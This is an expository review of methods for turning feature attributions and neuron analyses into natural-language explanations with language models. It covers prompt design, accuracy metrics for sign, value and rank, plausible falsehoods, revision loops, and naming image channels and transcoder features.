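3. It writes a prompt with a description of the task, the prediction and a table of the selected features. Each row gives a feature's name, meaning, value and relevance.
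4. It adds instructions about the content, length and style of the text.
5. The language model returns a short explanation, which researchers call a narrative.

For a text classifier, the table lists words or phrases instead of features. For example, Feldhus and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe attributions for film reviews.

In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) apply the method to two neural networks, one for faults in power systems and one for the energy use of buildings. They test the attributions before the language model writes the explanation. Fidelity measures how closely the SHAP values add up to the network's output, and stability measures how much they change when the input changes slightly. The prompt includes the test results along with the prediction and the top features. Including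 the results is useful because the energy network's SHAP values proved very sensitive to small changes, and an explanation should not present such values as reliable. Both tests check only the attributions, so neither would catch a mistake in the text.

Much of the research on errors in narratives studies explanations of random forests, which are collections of decision trees, rather than neural networks. This probably makes little difference to the writing step, since the language model receives the same kind of table either way.

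### What to put in the prompt

A bare pair such as "savings, +0.05" does not show whether the applicant has any savings, so the language model has to guess. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) therefore adds the feature's value, its average in the training data and a short description to the prompt. A SHAP value that is positive for "good risk" is negative for "bad risk", which is a common source of confusion, so the prompt gives the values for one class only and asks the model to describe every effect relative to that class. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) replaces the overall average with the average among people who received a favourable decision, which is a more relevant comparison for someone who has been refused.

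Clear instructions about order and direction help considerably. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a long prompt that included these instructions with a short one that had the same data but not the instructions. Depending on the model, the narratives gave the correct direction for 96% to 99% of the effects with the long prompt, but only 77% to 92% with the short one.

More elaborate prompting methods add little. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and had two language models rate them from 1 to 5. A plain instruction scored 4.35 on average. Writing several drafts and merging them scored 4.44 but used seven times as many tokens. Two prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 4.17 and 4.01, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that such reasoning makes the explanations worse.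 But those two averages leave out DeepSeek-R1, whose texts scored highest overall, so they are not comparable with the others.

The choice of language model mattered much more. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, which may have raised its score.

Including more features makes an explanation more complete but less accurate. When *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) doubled the number of features from four to eight, the share that the drafts ranked correctly by importance fell from about 90% to 75%, while the share with the right direction stayed at 96%. But in the credit-risk system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), the top four features had an average coverage of only 72%.

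An explanation's tone can depend on information that the predictive model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues scored the tone of each narrative by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the total of the two. When GPT-4.1 explained why students had to take remedial classes, it wrote less positively to boys (0.37) than to girls (0.44), although the predictive model had not used the student's sex. Relabelling the girls as boys, with the rest of their records unchanged, lowered their score to 0.36. The difference disappeared when the prompt left out the student's sex.

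### Value, sign and rank accuracy

General ratings of quality cannot show whether a narrative is faithful. Lukassen and colleagues also had the models write explanations without attributions, using only the prediction and the feature values. These explanations scored 4.24 on average, against 4.28 for those written with SHAP or LIME. The attributions made a significant difference only to how useful the judges thought the text would be to experts, and that difference was small.

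Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instead compare the individual claims in a narrative with the table. They use three measures:

- *Value accuracy* is the share of stated feature values that match the data.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of features whose described effect has the same direction as their relevance.
- *Rank accuracy* is the share of features whose described importance matches their place in the order of absolute relevance.

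Suppose a network approves a loan, and the language model writes, "Your monthly income of 5,200 euros was the main reason for the approval. Your age of 23 counted against you, and your lack of savings did too, but less."

| Feature | Value | Relevance | Effect in the narrative | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,200 | +0.30 | raised the score | yes |
| Age | 23 | −0.12 | lowered the score | yes |
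| Savings | none | +0.05 | lowered the score | no |

Value and rank accuracy are both 3 out of 3, but sign accuracy is 2 out of 3. The sign error is easy to miss because most people would expect a lack of savings to count against an applicant. An applicant who believed the explanation might start saving to improve the score, although the attribution gives no reason to think this would help.

An automatic accuracy check uses a second language model to read the narrative and list each feature with its claimed rank, sign and value. This model does not receive the SHAP values, so it cannot copy the right answers. Ordinary code then compares the list with the table.

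This extraction step is fairly reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it on 60 narratives written from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and the extractor found errors in all of them. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives written by people, and seven of those eight contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. But shuffling usually creates several errors at once, so the test on shuffled values does not prove that the extractor would detect a single reversed sign. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, and 94 were entirely correct.

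If a narrative swaps two features in the ranking, this counts as two rank errors. Studies differ in how they score missing values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ignore features without a value, while He and Martens count them as correct. If a narrative gives values for two of four features and gets one wrong, the first method gives a value accuracy of 50% and the second gives 75%.

Many texts can also contain errors even when most individual claims are accurate. He and Martens's initial drafts had a value accuracy of 99%, a sign accuracy of 96% and a rank accuracy of 90%, yet 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. In the loan narrative, eight of the nine claims are correct, but the other would still give the reader a false belief about savings.

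### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues studied narratives for people who had received an unfavourable decision. They trained a random forest on each of four datasets of German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law school applicants. From each dataset they selected 100 people for whom the model would make an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a loan or assigning remedial classes. Five language models then wrote a narrative for each person about the three most relevant features.

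| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

The models mostly copied numbers correctly, and the large differences were in sign and rank. For German loans, GPT-4o mini did only slightly better than chance on signs.

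In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The smaller models made this error for 51% to 59% of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it for 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attribution a *plausible falsehood*.

The error about savings in the loan example also occurs with real data. Among the German applicants, having no known savings, no current account or a "critical" credit history could count in a person's favour, even though each sounds unfavourable. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

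Van den Bulck and colleagues identify two causes of plausible falsehoods. One is that the language model's learned associations override the table. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

The other cause is that the prompt may contain no feature that supports the decision. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed towards passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then described some of these strengths as risks. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class included the words "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

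These students were probably assigned remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold so low that a predicted failure risk of 10% was enough. SHAP values measure the difference from an average prediction, so a student could have a below-average risk and still be above the threshold. The prompt contained both the student's risk and the threshold, so the language model could have written an accurate explanation, such as "Your risk of failing is low, but the school assigns remedial classes to everyone above 10%."

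GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It told some employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", which was the most common value among employees with a favourable decision. It did this in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included personal attributes such as gender and age, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt left them out. Leaving them out can therefore make the tone fairer but the facts less accurate, at least with a weak model.

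Such errors can affect some groups more than others even if the language model ignores group membership. In the Saudi data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. To confirm that the features were responsible, the researchers ran a similar comparison by age. Relabelling young employees as older hardly changed the accuracy of their narratives (from 34% to 32%).

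Newer language models will probably make fewer of these errors, as Van den Bulck and colleagues expect. But small models are likely to remain in use because a bank can run them on its own computers without sending customers' data to another company.

### Why errors follow expectations

A language model learns from its training text that a statement like "A lack of savings hurt the application" is far more common than "A lack of savings helped." As a result, when the table supports the less common statement, the model does not always follow the table.

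Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing all the signs in the table, along with the order of importance. A narrative might then have to explain why scoring goals made a football team less likely to win an award. The four language models got at most 4% of the signs wrong with the original tables, but with the reversed tables they wrongly restored the original direction in 15% to 31% of cases. In the student data, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had previously failed, where the reversed effect was especially hard to justify.

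The prompt may contribute to the problem, because it asked the model to suggest briefly why each feature had its effect. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to depart from a sufficiently unreasonable table when it has to explain it.

These errors therefore tend to occur where an explanation would be most valuable. If a network treats past failures as an advantage, it may have learned something false, and a developer needs to know. A narrative that describes those failures as a disadvantage, as readers would expect, hides the fault. The template text of Forrest and colleagues, by contrast, stated that delayed payments had counted in an applicant's favour, so readers could question it.

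### Checking and revising the text

If software can find errors in a narrative, it can also send the narrative back for correction. The system that He and Martens built for this purpose has up to four parts:

- A *narrator* writes and revises the text.
- A *faithfulness evaluator* extracts the claims, compares them with the table and reports which features have an error in rank, sign or value.
- An optional *critic* adds the correction, for example that the effect of savings should be positive. Fixed rules or a language model can do this.
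- An optional *coherence agent* suggests ways to make the text flow better.

They tested the system on 20 cases from each of five datasets on student results, football awards, German loans, diabetes and strokes. All tests began with the same 100 drafts by an earlier DeepSeek model, and the system revised each faulty draft up to twice. The table shows how many narratives the evaluator still marked as unfaithful at the end.

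| Language model | Error reports only | With rule-based corrections | With corrections and coherence advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the number from about 30 to 3 when the critic identified only which features had errors. Its sign accuracy rose from 96% to 100% and its rank accuracy from 90% to 99%. Three of the other models did much better when the critic also supplied the right answer.

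Advice from the coherence agent undid most of the progress. For example, the agent would suggest grouping all the favourable factors together, so the factors were no longer in order of importance. It sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense. A developer who wants both fluency and accuracy should therefore check faithfulness last, after any changes to the style.

The results probably overstate the benefit for a model that already writes good drafts. He and Martens chose the worst of four sets of drafts to leave room for improvement. When GPT-5 revised its own drafts, sign accuracy rose only from 98% to 100% and rank accuracy from 93% to 95%.

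In each test, the same language model also wrote the revisions and extracted the claims. He and Martens examined the narratives that the evaluator rejected, but there were too many accepted ones to check by hand, so nobody knows how many of those still contained errors. A model biased towards describing a lack of savings as harmful could, in principle, make the same mistake when it writes a sentence and when it extracts the claim from it.

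Many of the remaining rejections were false alarms, often about rank. If a text calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", it is unclear which is larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes solved this by writing "the second most impactful factor", which is also clearer for human readers. Letting five models vote on the extraction reduced Claude's remaining failures from 3 to 1. But with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, voting often made the results worse, because weaker models could outvote it. Extra rounds of revision rarely helped, since most models stopped improving after two.

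A revision loop can correct only the kinds of errors its evaluator checks for. It usually makes the text match the attributions more closely in value, sign and rank, but it does not guarantee a match. Even a narrative that gets all three right may contain invented reasons or accurately report an attribution that is itself wrong.

### A credit-risk system that failed a simple check

Pratama and Tseng built a credit-risk system with the usual precautions and examined its written explanations. The system predicts defaults by combining four tree-based models and a neural network, and explains each prediction by averaging SHAP and LIME scores. The prompt lists the four strongest factors, each labeled "increases risk" or "decreases risk". Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, then writes two or three sentences. It always chooses the most likely next word, so the same prompt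 gives the same text.

Their check has three parts:

- *Membership:* every factor in the text must be among those in the prompt.
- *Direction:* the text must describe each effect with the right sign.
- *Coverage:* the text must mention the strongest factor. (This is a yes-or-no test, unlike coverage as a share of the total absolute relevance.)

They applied it to a loan application from a 34-year-old tenant who had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% chance of default. According to the narrative, the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and the venture increased it further.

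The text failed all three parts. It gave the wrong direction for three of the four factors it named, because age, income and the venture had each lowered the predicted risk. It named age, which was in the applicant's profile in the prompt but was not one of the four factors in the list. It also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect (+0.33) and is the obvious reason to worry about someone who wants to borrow a full year's income.

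This is one case with one small model, and Pratama and Tseng stress that it doesn't show how often such failures occur. It shows that precautions in the prompt are not enough, because the prompt stated the correct directions in words. Always choosing the most likely next word didn't help either, since it only makes the error repeatable.

They recommend running the check on each narrative and printing a template text whenever it fails. This is sensible for decisions that matter, since the fallback takes almost no extra work. The direction test is harder than it looks, because a simple search can find the word "income", but working out whether a sentence describes it as an advantage requires an extractor, which can make mistakes.

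The check also does not test the attribution itself. SHAP and LIME ranked the factors differently, and LIME's top feature was only eleventh in SHAP. A narrative could faithfully report the average of the two and match neither. An applicant's earlier defaults ranked 16th out of 17 in SHAP because the lender's credit grade already reflected them. A narrative that mentioned the grade but not the defaults would pass the check and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know.

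### Constraints, slots and tables

As an alternative to correcting a narrative after it is written, Pratama and Tseng suggest that future work could use *constrained decoding*, in which software limits the words that the language model may choose. After "Your lack of savings", for instance, it could allow "raised" and block "lowered". But the model could then continue with "raised concerns about your application", which uses the permitted word and reverses the meaning. Longer fixed phrases such as "raised the score" would prevent this, though the next sentence could still describe the lack of savings as a weakness.

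*Slots* are a simpler safeguard for numbers. The language model writes a marker such as "[income]", and the software replaces it with the figure from the data, which would prevent the model from misstating it. But value accuracy was at least 93% for every model that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, so slots for numbers would fix only the least common kind of error. The words around a slot can also be wrong, such as "low" in "your low income of 5,200 euros".

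Slots could also cover the direction of each effect. The software would then write "Your lack of savings raised the score slightly", and the language model would only link such sentences. The result is close to a template and loses some of the fluency the language model was meant to provide. The linking words still need checking, because "unfortunately" in front of a correct sentence would suggest the wrong direction.

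Printing the attribution table beside the narrative leaves readers to check one against the other. Someone who understands the signs could see that the text contradicts the relevance of +0.05 for savings. But many people want a text because they find such tables and plots hard to read. A line in plain words would serve them better, such as "Raised the score: income, no savings. Lowered the score: age." If this line disagrees with the narrative, readers may not know which to believe, so the software should compare the two before anyone sees them.

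None of the 2026 studies tested slots or a table beside the text, so the support for both comes from reasoning. The evidence for checking and revising is better, although it comes mostly from tabular datasets with a handful of features.

### Reasons that no attribution supports

Narratives often give a reason for each effect, as in "Your high income raised the score because it shows financial stability." The relevance of +0.30 supports the claim that income raised the score, but nothing in the table supports the reason, because the attribution measures only how much income contributed. The network may have learned something different, for example that people with high incomes tended to ask for smaller loans.

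Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such reasons *assumptions* and extract them along with the other claims. They tried to measure how reasonable an assumption is by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a sentence unlikely:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gives to the N tokens of the sentence. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, the perplexity rose for 42 of them.

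However, the measure failed on the narratives from reversed tables. Their assumptions should have been less reasonable, but perplexity fell for two of the four language models. A language model can apparently produce a plausible reason for an effect in either direction. If the two reasons are equally plausible, neither gives us information about the network.

Revision can make a reason sound more certain than it was. In an example from He and Martens, a student's perfect attendance had counted against passing. The draft suggested that this "may signal other unmeasured factors". The coherence agent proposed replacing this phrase with "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors", which turns a guess into a statement about the model. Both versions would pass a check of value, sign and rank.

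Some reasons contradict what the language model has been told. Van den Bulck and colleagues stated in their prompts that the predictive model had not used the students' health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health, and in nearly half of these mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. A membership check would catch this error, because health was not in the attribution.

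The main argument for adding reasons is that people need context to make sense of an effect. "Income: +0.30" means little to an applicant, and Cedro and Martens showed how easily a bare list can mislead. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite an earlier study by members of their group, in which lay users and experts both preferred narratives to the raw SHAP output and found them easier to understand. But preference is weak evidence because, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out, such surveys measured what people liked and not whether the narratives were faithful.

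Software can supply much of the useful context without guessing about the network. It can give the average income of approved applicants, the threshold for approval and the meaning of each feature, and check all of them against the data. General knowledge can also help if the text presents it as such, as in "Lenders often see a high income as a sign of stability." This sentence describes lenders rather than the network, and readers can judge it for themselves.

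Material that a model adds can also leave less room for the explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections in at most 250 words, it sometimes stated that race and gender had played no role. Narratives with this statement mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% in narratives without it. The statement appeared in 38% of the narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, so non-white applicants more often received a less complete explanation.

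The prompt can include an instruction for the language model to point out surprising effects instead of explaining them. For the loan applicant, the sentence would then be "Your lack of savings raised the score slightly, which is unusual, and we do not know why the network responds this way."

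## Describing relevant image regions and hidden units

An explanation of a loan decision can use the names of the inputs, but pixels have no names. A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network detected there. When a network labels a photograph "Northern flicker", a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap may mark the bird's eye and the red stripe on its head without showing whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered. A program that writes explanations therefore needs a name for the highlighted region, or for the hidden units that responded to it, and that name can be wrong even if every relevance score is correct.

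### Captioning the highlighted region

The simplest solution is to name whatever lies under the heatmap. Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, do this with a template:

1. Software computes a GradCAM heatmap and keeps the pixels above a threshold. It treats each connected patch as one object and draws a rectangle around it.
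2. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, chooses the name that best fits the contents of the rectangle from the labels of COCO, a standard set of photographs.
3. The program notes the object's size, its place in a 3 × 3 grid, its three most relevant parts and its three main colours.
4. It fills in the template with these details.

CLIP receives only the cropped picture, so it can name an object that the network did not use. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass around their legs. The rectangle around the grass also contains the legs, and CLIP will probably label it "cow". The caption then suggests that the network recognised the animal, as most readers would expect, and hides its reliance on grass.

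The published captions contain simpler errors too. One heatmap covers a go-kart and its driver, but the caption mentions only a "car". COCO has no label for go-karts, so CLIP could not have named the go-kart correctly. Another caption calls one of two identical objects a "kite" and the other a "bird".

Tursun and colleagues then gave the captions to ChatGPT and asked it to assess the network. In one prompt, the captions of two heatmaps are swapped, so the caption for "tiger cat" describes a dog and the caption for "bull mastiff" describes a cat. According to the prompt's introduction, each heatmap lay on the matching animal. ChatGPT repeated both descriptions and still reached the same conclusion as the introduction, without noticing the contradiction.

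### The horse and the source tag

A faithful caption may have to mention parts of the image outside the object being classified, as a well-known case shows. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors, both trained on the same 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. For the neural network, the LRP heatmap marked the horse and rider. For the older model, it marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming their source.

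Two interventions confirmed that the older model relied on this tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

A faithful explanation would be "The model labelled this picture 'horse' mainly because of the source tag in the lower left corner." A captioner limited to COCO's labels cannot produce this sentence because COCO has no label for text. A captioner that describes the whole picture would mention the horse and rider instead. Even "an unidentified pattern in the lower left corner" would be better than either captioner's output, because it would lead someone to look there.

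One such sentence would not show how often the model uses the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity and found four strategies, which relied on the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The same analysis showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps by eye. The analysis only forms the groups, so a person still has to inspect and name them.

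*Where is the Model Looking At?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids captioning by training the network to predict named attributes, such as "yellow throat", along with the class. The method then uses a gradient to select the three attributes that most influence the class, and puts them in a sentence. The names come from labelled training data, and the network does compute the attributes. But the final class prediction is a weighted sum of two predictions, one of which bypasses the attributes, so the sentence can leave out whatever that prediction relied on. The sentence also cannot mention anything outside the attribute list, such as a source tag.

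### Passing relevance through one channel at a time

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP to show which hidden units contributed to each part of a heatmap. During the backward pass, CRP keeps the relevance of chosen units in a layer, sets the other units' relevance to zero, and otherwise follows the usual LRP rules. In the loan network, CRP would split the basic rule's −2 for debt into −3 through h1 and +1 through h2. The relevances that the inputs receive through a unit add up to that unit's own relevance, which measures how much the unit mattered for this output.

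In a convolutional network, the chosen unit is usually a channel, the output of one filter applied across the whole picture. Passing relevance through one channel gives a heatmap for whatever that channel detects. For the woodpecker, one channel's heatmap marks the red stripe, and the reference pictures for that channel are all red, which suggests that the colour contributed to the network's output.

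The name given to a channel depends on which reference pictures are chosen. The older method selects the pictures that activate the channel most strongly, while CRP selects those in which the channel received the most relevance for an output. In VGG-16, some channels counted towards the class "safe" because of a watermark on the photograph. The most strongly activating pictures suggested that these channels detect white strokes, but the most relevant ones showed that the network used them to detect written characters.

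One of these channels also helps to recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. A program that stored only the name "watermark" for this channel would report a watermark in a picture of a puma. Because CRP can select reference pictures for one class at a time, a program can instead look up a different name for the channel for each class.

Relevance also shows whether a channel supports or opposes a prediction, which activation does not. Several VGG-16 channels respond to buttons of any kind. In a picture of a remote control, those for round buttons have positive relevance, while one for rectangular computer keys is active but has negative relevance. An explanation that listed the active channels would wrongly give computer keys as a reason for "remote control".

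### From influential neurons to a paragraph

CRP produces heatmaps and reference pictures, and a person has to put them into words. Two projects automate this step. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, use plain LRP to find the important channels, which they call neurons:

1. LRP selects the ten neurons with the highest relevance for the prediction.
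2. MILAN, a program that describes neurons, finds the training pictures that activate each one most strongly and writes a short phrase about what they have in common.
3. The software divides the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and notes the cells where the neuron's activation is more than half its maximum.
4. It stores the predicted class, the phrases and the positions in a structured record.
5. GPT-4 turns the record into a paragraph.

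For a photograph of a lake, the resulting explanation was that the network predicted "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half, "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half, walkways at the bottom and "items with straight features" on the left.

The record omits the relevances, so GPT-4 cannot determine which neuron mattered most. It also omits neurons that counted against the class. The positions give where a neuron was active, which can differ from where it supported the prediction, as the button channels show.

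Wojciechowski and colleagues compared their texts with those from the image captioner Show, Attend and Tell and from NLX-GPT, which is trained to answer questions about pictures and explain its answers. Ten people rated the texts from 1 to 5. In further tests, annotators used the texts to decide which parts of the picture to cover or which neurons to switch off, and the researchers recorded how often the prediction changed.

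| Test | Show, Attend and Tell | NLX-GPT | Neuron pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Easy to understand | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Prediction changes when the parts named are covered | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Prediction changes when everything else is covered (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Prediction changes when up to five neurons are off | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The last row does not test whether MILAN's names for the neurons are accurate, although it looks like the best evidence of faithfulness. The annotators chose the neurons from a list of MILAN's phrases, and the pipeline builds its texts from the same phrases. Suppose MILAN had described a neuron for triangular outlines as "volcanoes". The text would mention volcanoes, the annotator would pick "volcanoes" from the list, and switching that neuron off would still change the prediction because LRP had selected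 an influential one. The result shows that LRP identified influential neurons and that annotators could still recognize MILAN's phrases after GPT-4 rewrote them.

Covering parts of the picture is a better test of the names, because the annotators had to find the described things in the image itself. But the pipeline's texts are longer and mention more places, so the annotators probably covered a larger area, up to the permitted half of the picture. In two thirds of cases, the prediction also changed when only the parts named in the text remained visible. Either the texts omit something the prediction depends on, or the white rectangles themselves change the prediction, which is the usual problem with deletion tests.

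In a separate check of the final step, annotators found invented information in 8% of GPT-4's texts and omissions in 44%. GPT-4 was prompted to summarize, so some omissions were intentional. The positions were right in 82% of the texts, but the annotators judged only 58% correct overall.

### Naming and explaining with one language model

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) starts from CRP instead and uses GPT-4o both to name the patterns and to write the explanations. For each of the five most relevant channels of VGG-16, GPT-4o receives reference pictures with heatmaps and names their common pattern. In a second prompt, it receives this name, the original picture, the prediction, and the channel's heatmap and relevance, and explains how the pattern relates to the prediction. A third prompt asks it to summarize the five explanations without adding information.

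In one example, the network recognised an American chameleon. According to the summary, the most influential concept was "lizards" (40.62%), followed by elongated shapes (21.35%), green leaves or stems (21.29%), scaly texture (8.60%) and circular openings (8.14%), which GPT-4o matched to the lizard's eye. The leaves are a useful finding because they show that the network relied partly on the background. The percentages add up to exactly 100, so they must be shares of the combined relevance of these five channels. Readers will probably mistake them for shares of the whole prediction, although the layer has hundreds of other channels.

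The second prompt can also produce a plausible explanation from a bad channel name. In a picture of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant channel responded to the French fries. GPT-4o had named this channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", based on reference pictures of sticks and matches. It then described the fries as resembling such objects and explained that they supported the prediction because people often eat fries with cheeseburgers.

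A simpler explanation is that the channel detects parallel bars of any material. If so, replacing the fries with a bundle of sticks should barely change the "cheeseburger" score, but the score should fall if the network associates burgers with fries in particular. Kůr and colleagues did not run this test, so the remark about eating habits is a guess.

The instructions to GPT-4o even allow the text to mention things that are not in the picture. If a channel's name does not fit the highlighted region, GPT-4o must consider whether the two often occur together. The prompt gives the example of a camel standing on grass and a channel named "sand", where the expected answer is that the network recognised sand. The network may have learned to associate camels with sand, but the channel may also have the wrong name. There is a category for misidentified concepts, but GPT-4o can explain almost any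 mismatch as an association instead.

Twenty-one volunteers evaluated the texts by answering questions about eight pictures. They agreed in 78% of cases that the name described a visible pattern in the reference pictures, but in only 61% that the description matched the highlighted part of the original. The explanation was rated useful in 92% of answers for the most relevant channel, but in only 56% to 58% for the other four, so a shorter text might be better. Nobody changed the picture or the network to check the explanations, so these results measure plausibility.

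### When a unit has the wrong name

Both pipelines give each unit one name, but many units have more than one meaning. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to people and brackets, and another that responds to doughnuts and carrots. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. The number of meanings can also depend on the vocabulary, since a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports has two meanings if "airplane" and "airport" are separate concepts, but one if both fall under "aviation".

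Software can look for units with several meanings before naming them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides a unit's example pictures into two groups, represents each group as a direction in a space of meanings, and gives the unit a higher score the more the two directions differ. *CoE* (2025) finds that in ResNet-50, units with several meanings are most common in the middle stages and least common in the last stage, so units in the last stage are the safest to name.

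*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a unit several descriptions. It collects texts that strongly activate the unit, sorts them into a fixed number of clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. A program explaining a single prediction could then use the description of the cluster closest to the input.

Other units may have no suitable name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that a network can consistently use concepts that match no human category, and that researchers have hardly studied them. A language model asked to name such a unit will usually produce a name anyway. The program therefore needs to score each name and use a neutral phrase, such as "an unnamed pattern", when the score is low.

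Some common scores give high marks to names that are too broad or too narrow, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows with a neuron that responds to pets. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures show animals, 100 of these show pets, and 60 of the pets are dogs. The neuron is active for exactly the 100 pet pictures. *Recall* is the share of the neuron's pictures that fit the name. *Precision* is the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron. *Overlap* is the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

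| Name | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the right name, because recall doesn't distinguish it from "animal" and precision doesn't distinguish it from "dog". A name that is too broad is hard to spot in a finished text, because "The network detected an animal" is true of every picture of a cat, even though it doesn't explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "horse".

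In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced a method that is commonly used to score unit labels in language models. One language model writes a label for a unit based on examples. A second model uses the label to predict how strongly the unit responds to each word in a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

A good score shows that the label predicts when the unit is active, but it doesn't show how the unit affects the output. Finding that out requires changing the unit and observing the result. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language model agents can observe a unit, propose an explanation and check it with an intervention. They used 84 partly artificial transformer circuits with 163 annotated components. The agents often recovered useful explanations.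 With the stronger models, the first guess usually fitted the observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, programming errors or unresolved questions.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how hidden units influenced each other as well as the output, so a text based on one can describe intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs for language models as follows:

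1. They train a *transcoder*, a second network that reproduces the output of the model's feed-forward blocks using a large number of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they tend to have clearer meanings than the original neurons.
2. They run the model on a prompt, keep its attention weights fixed and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They compute the influence of each feature on later features and on the output.
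4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, write a label for it and group features that play the same role.

The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. If a feature for "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature for "Texas" is 0.5, the connection has a value of 2. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, much as relevances do in LRP.

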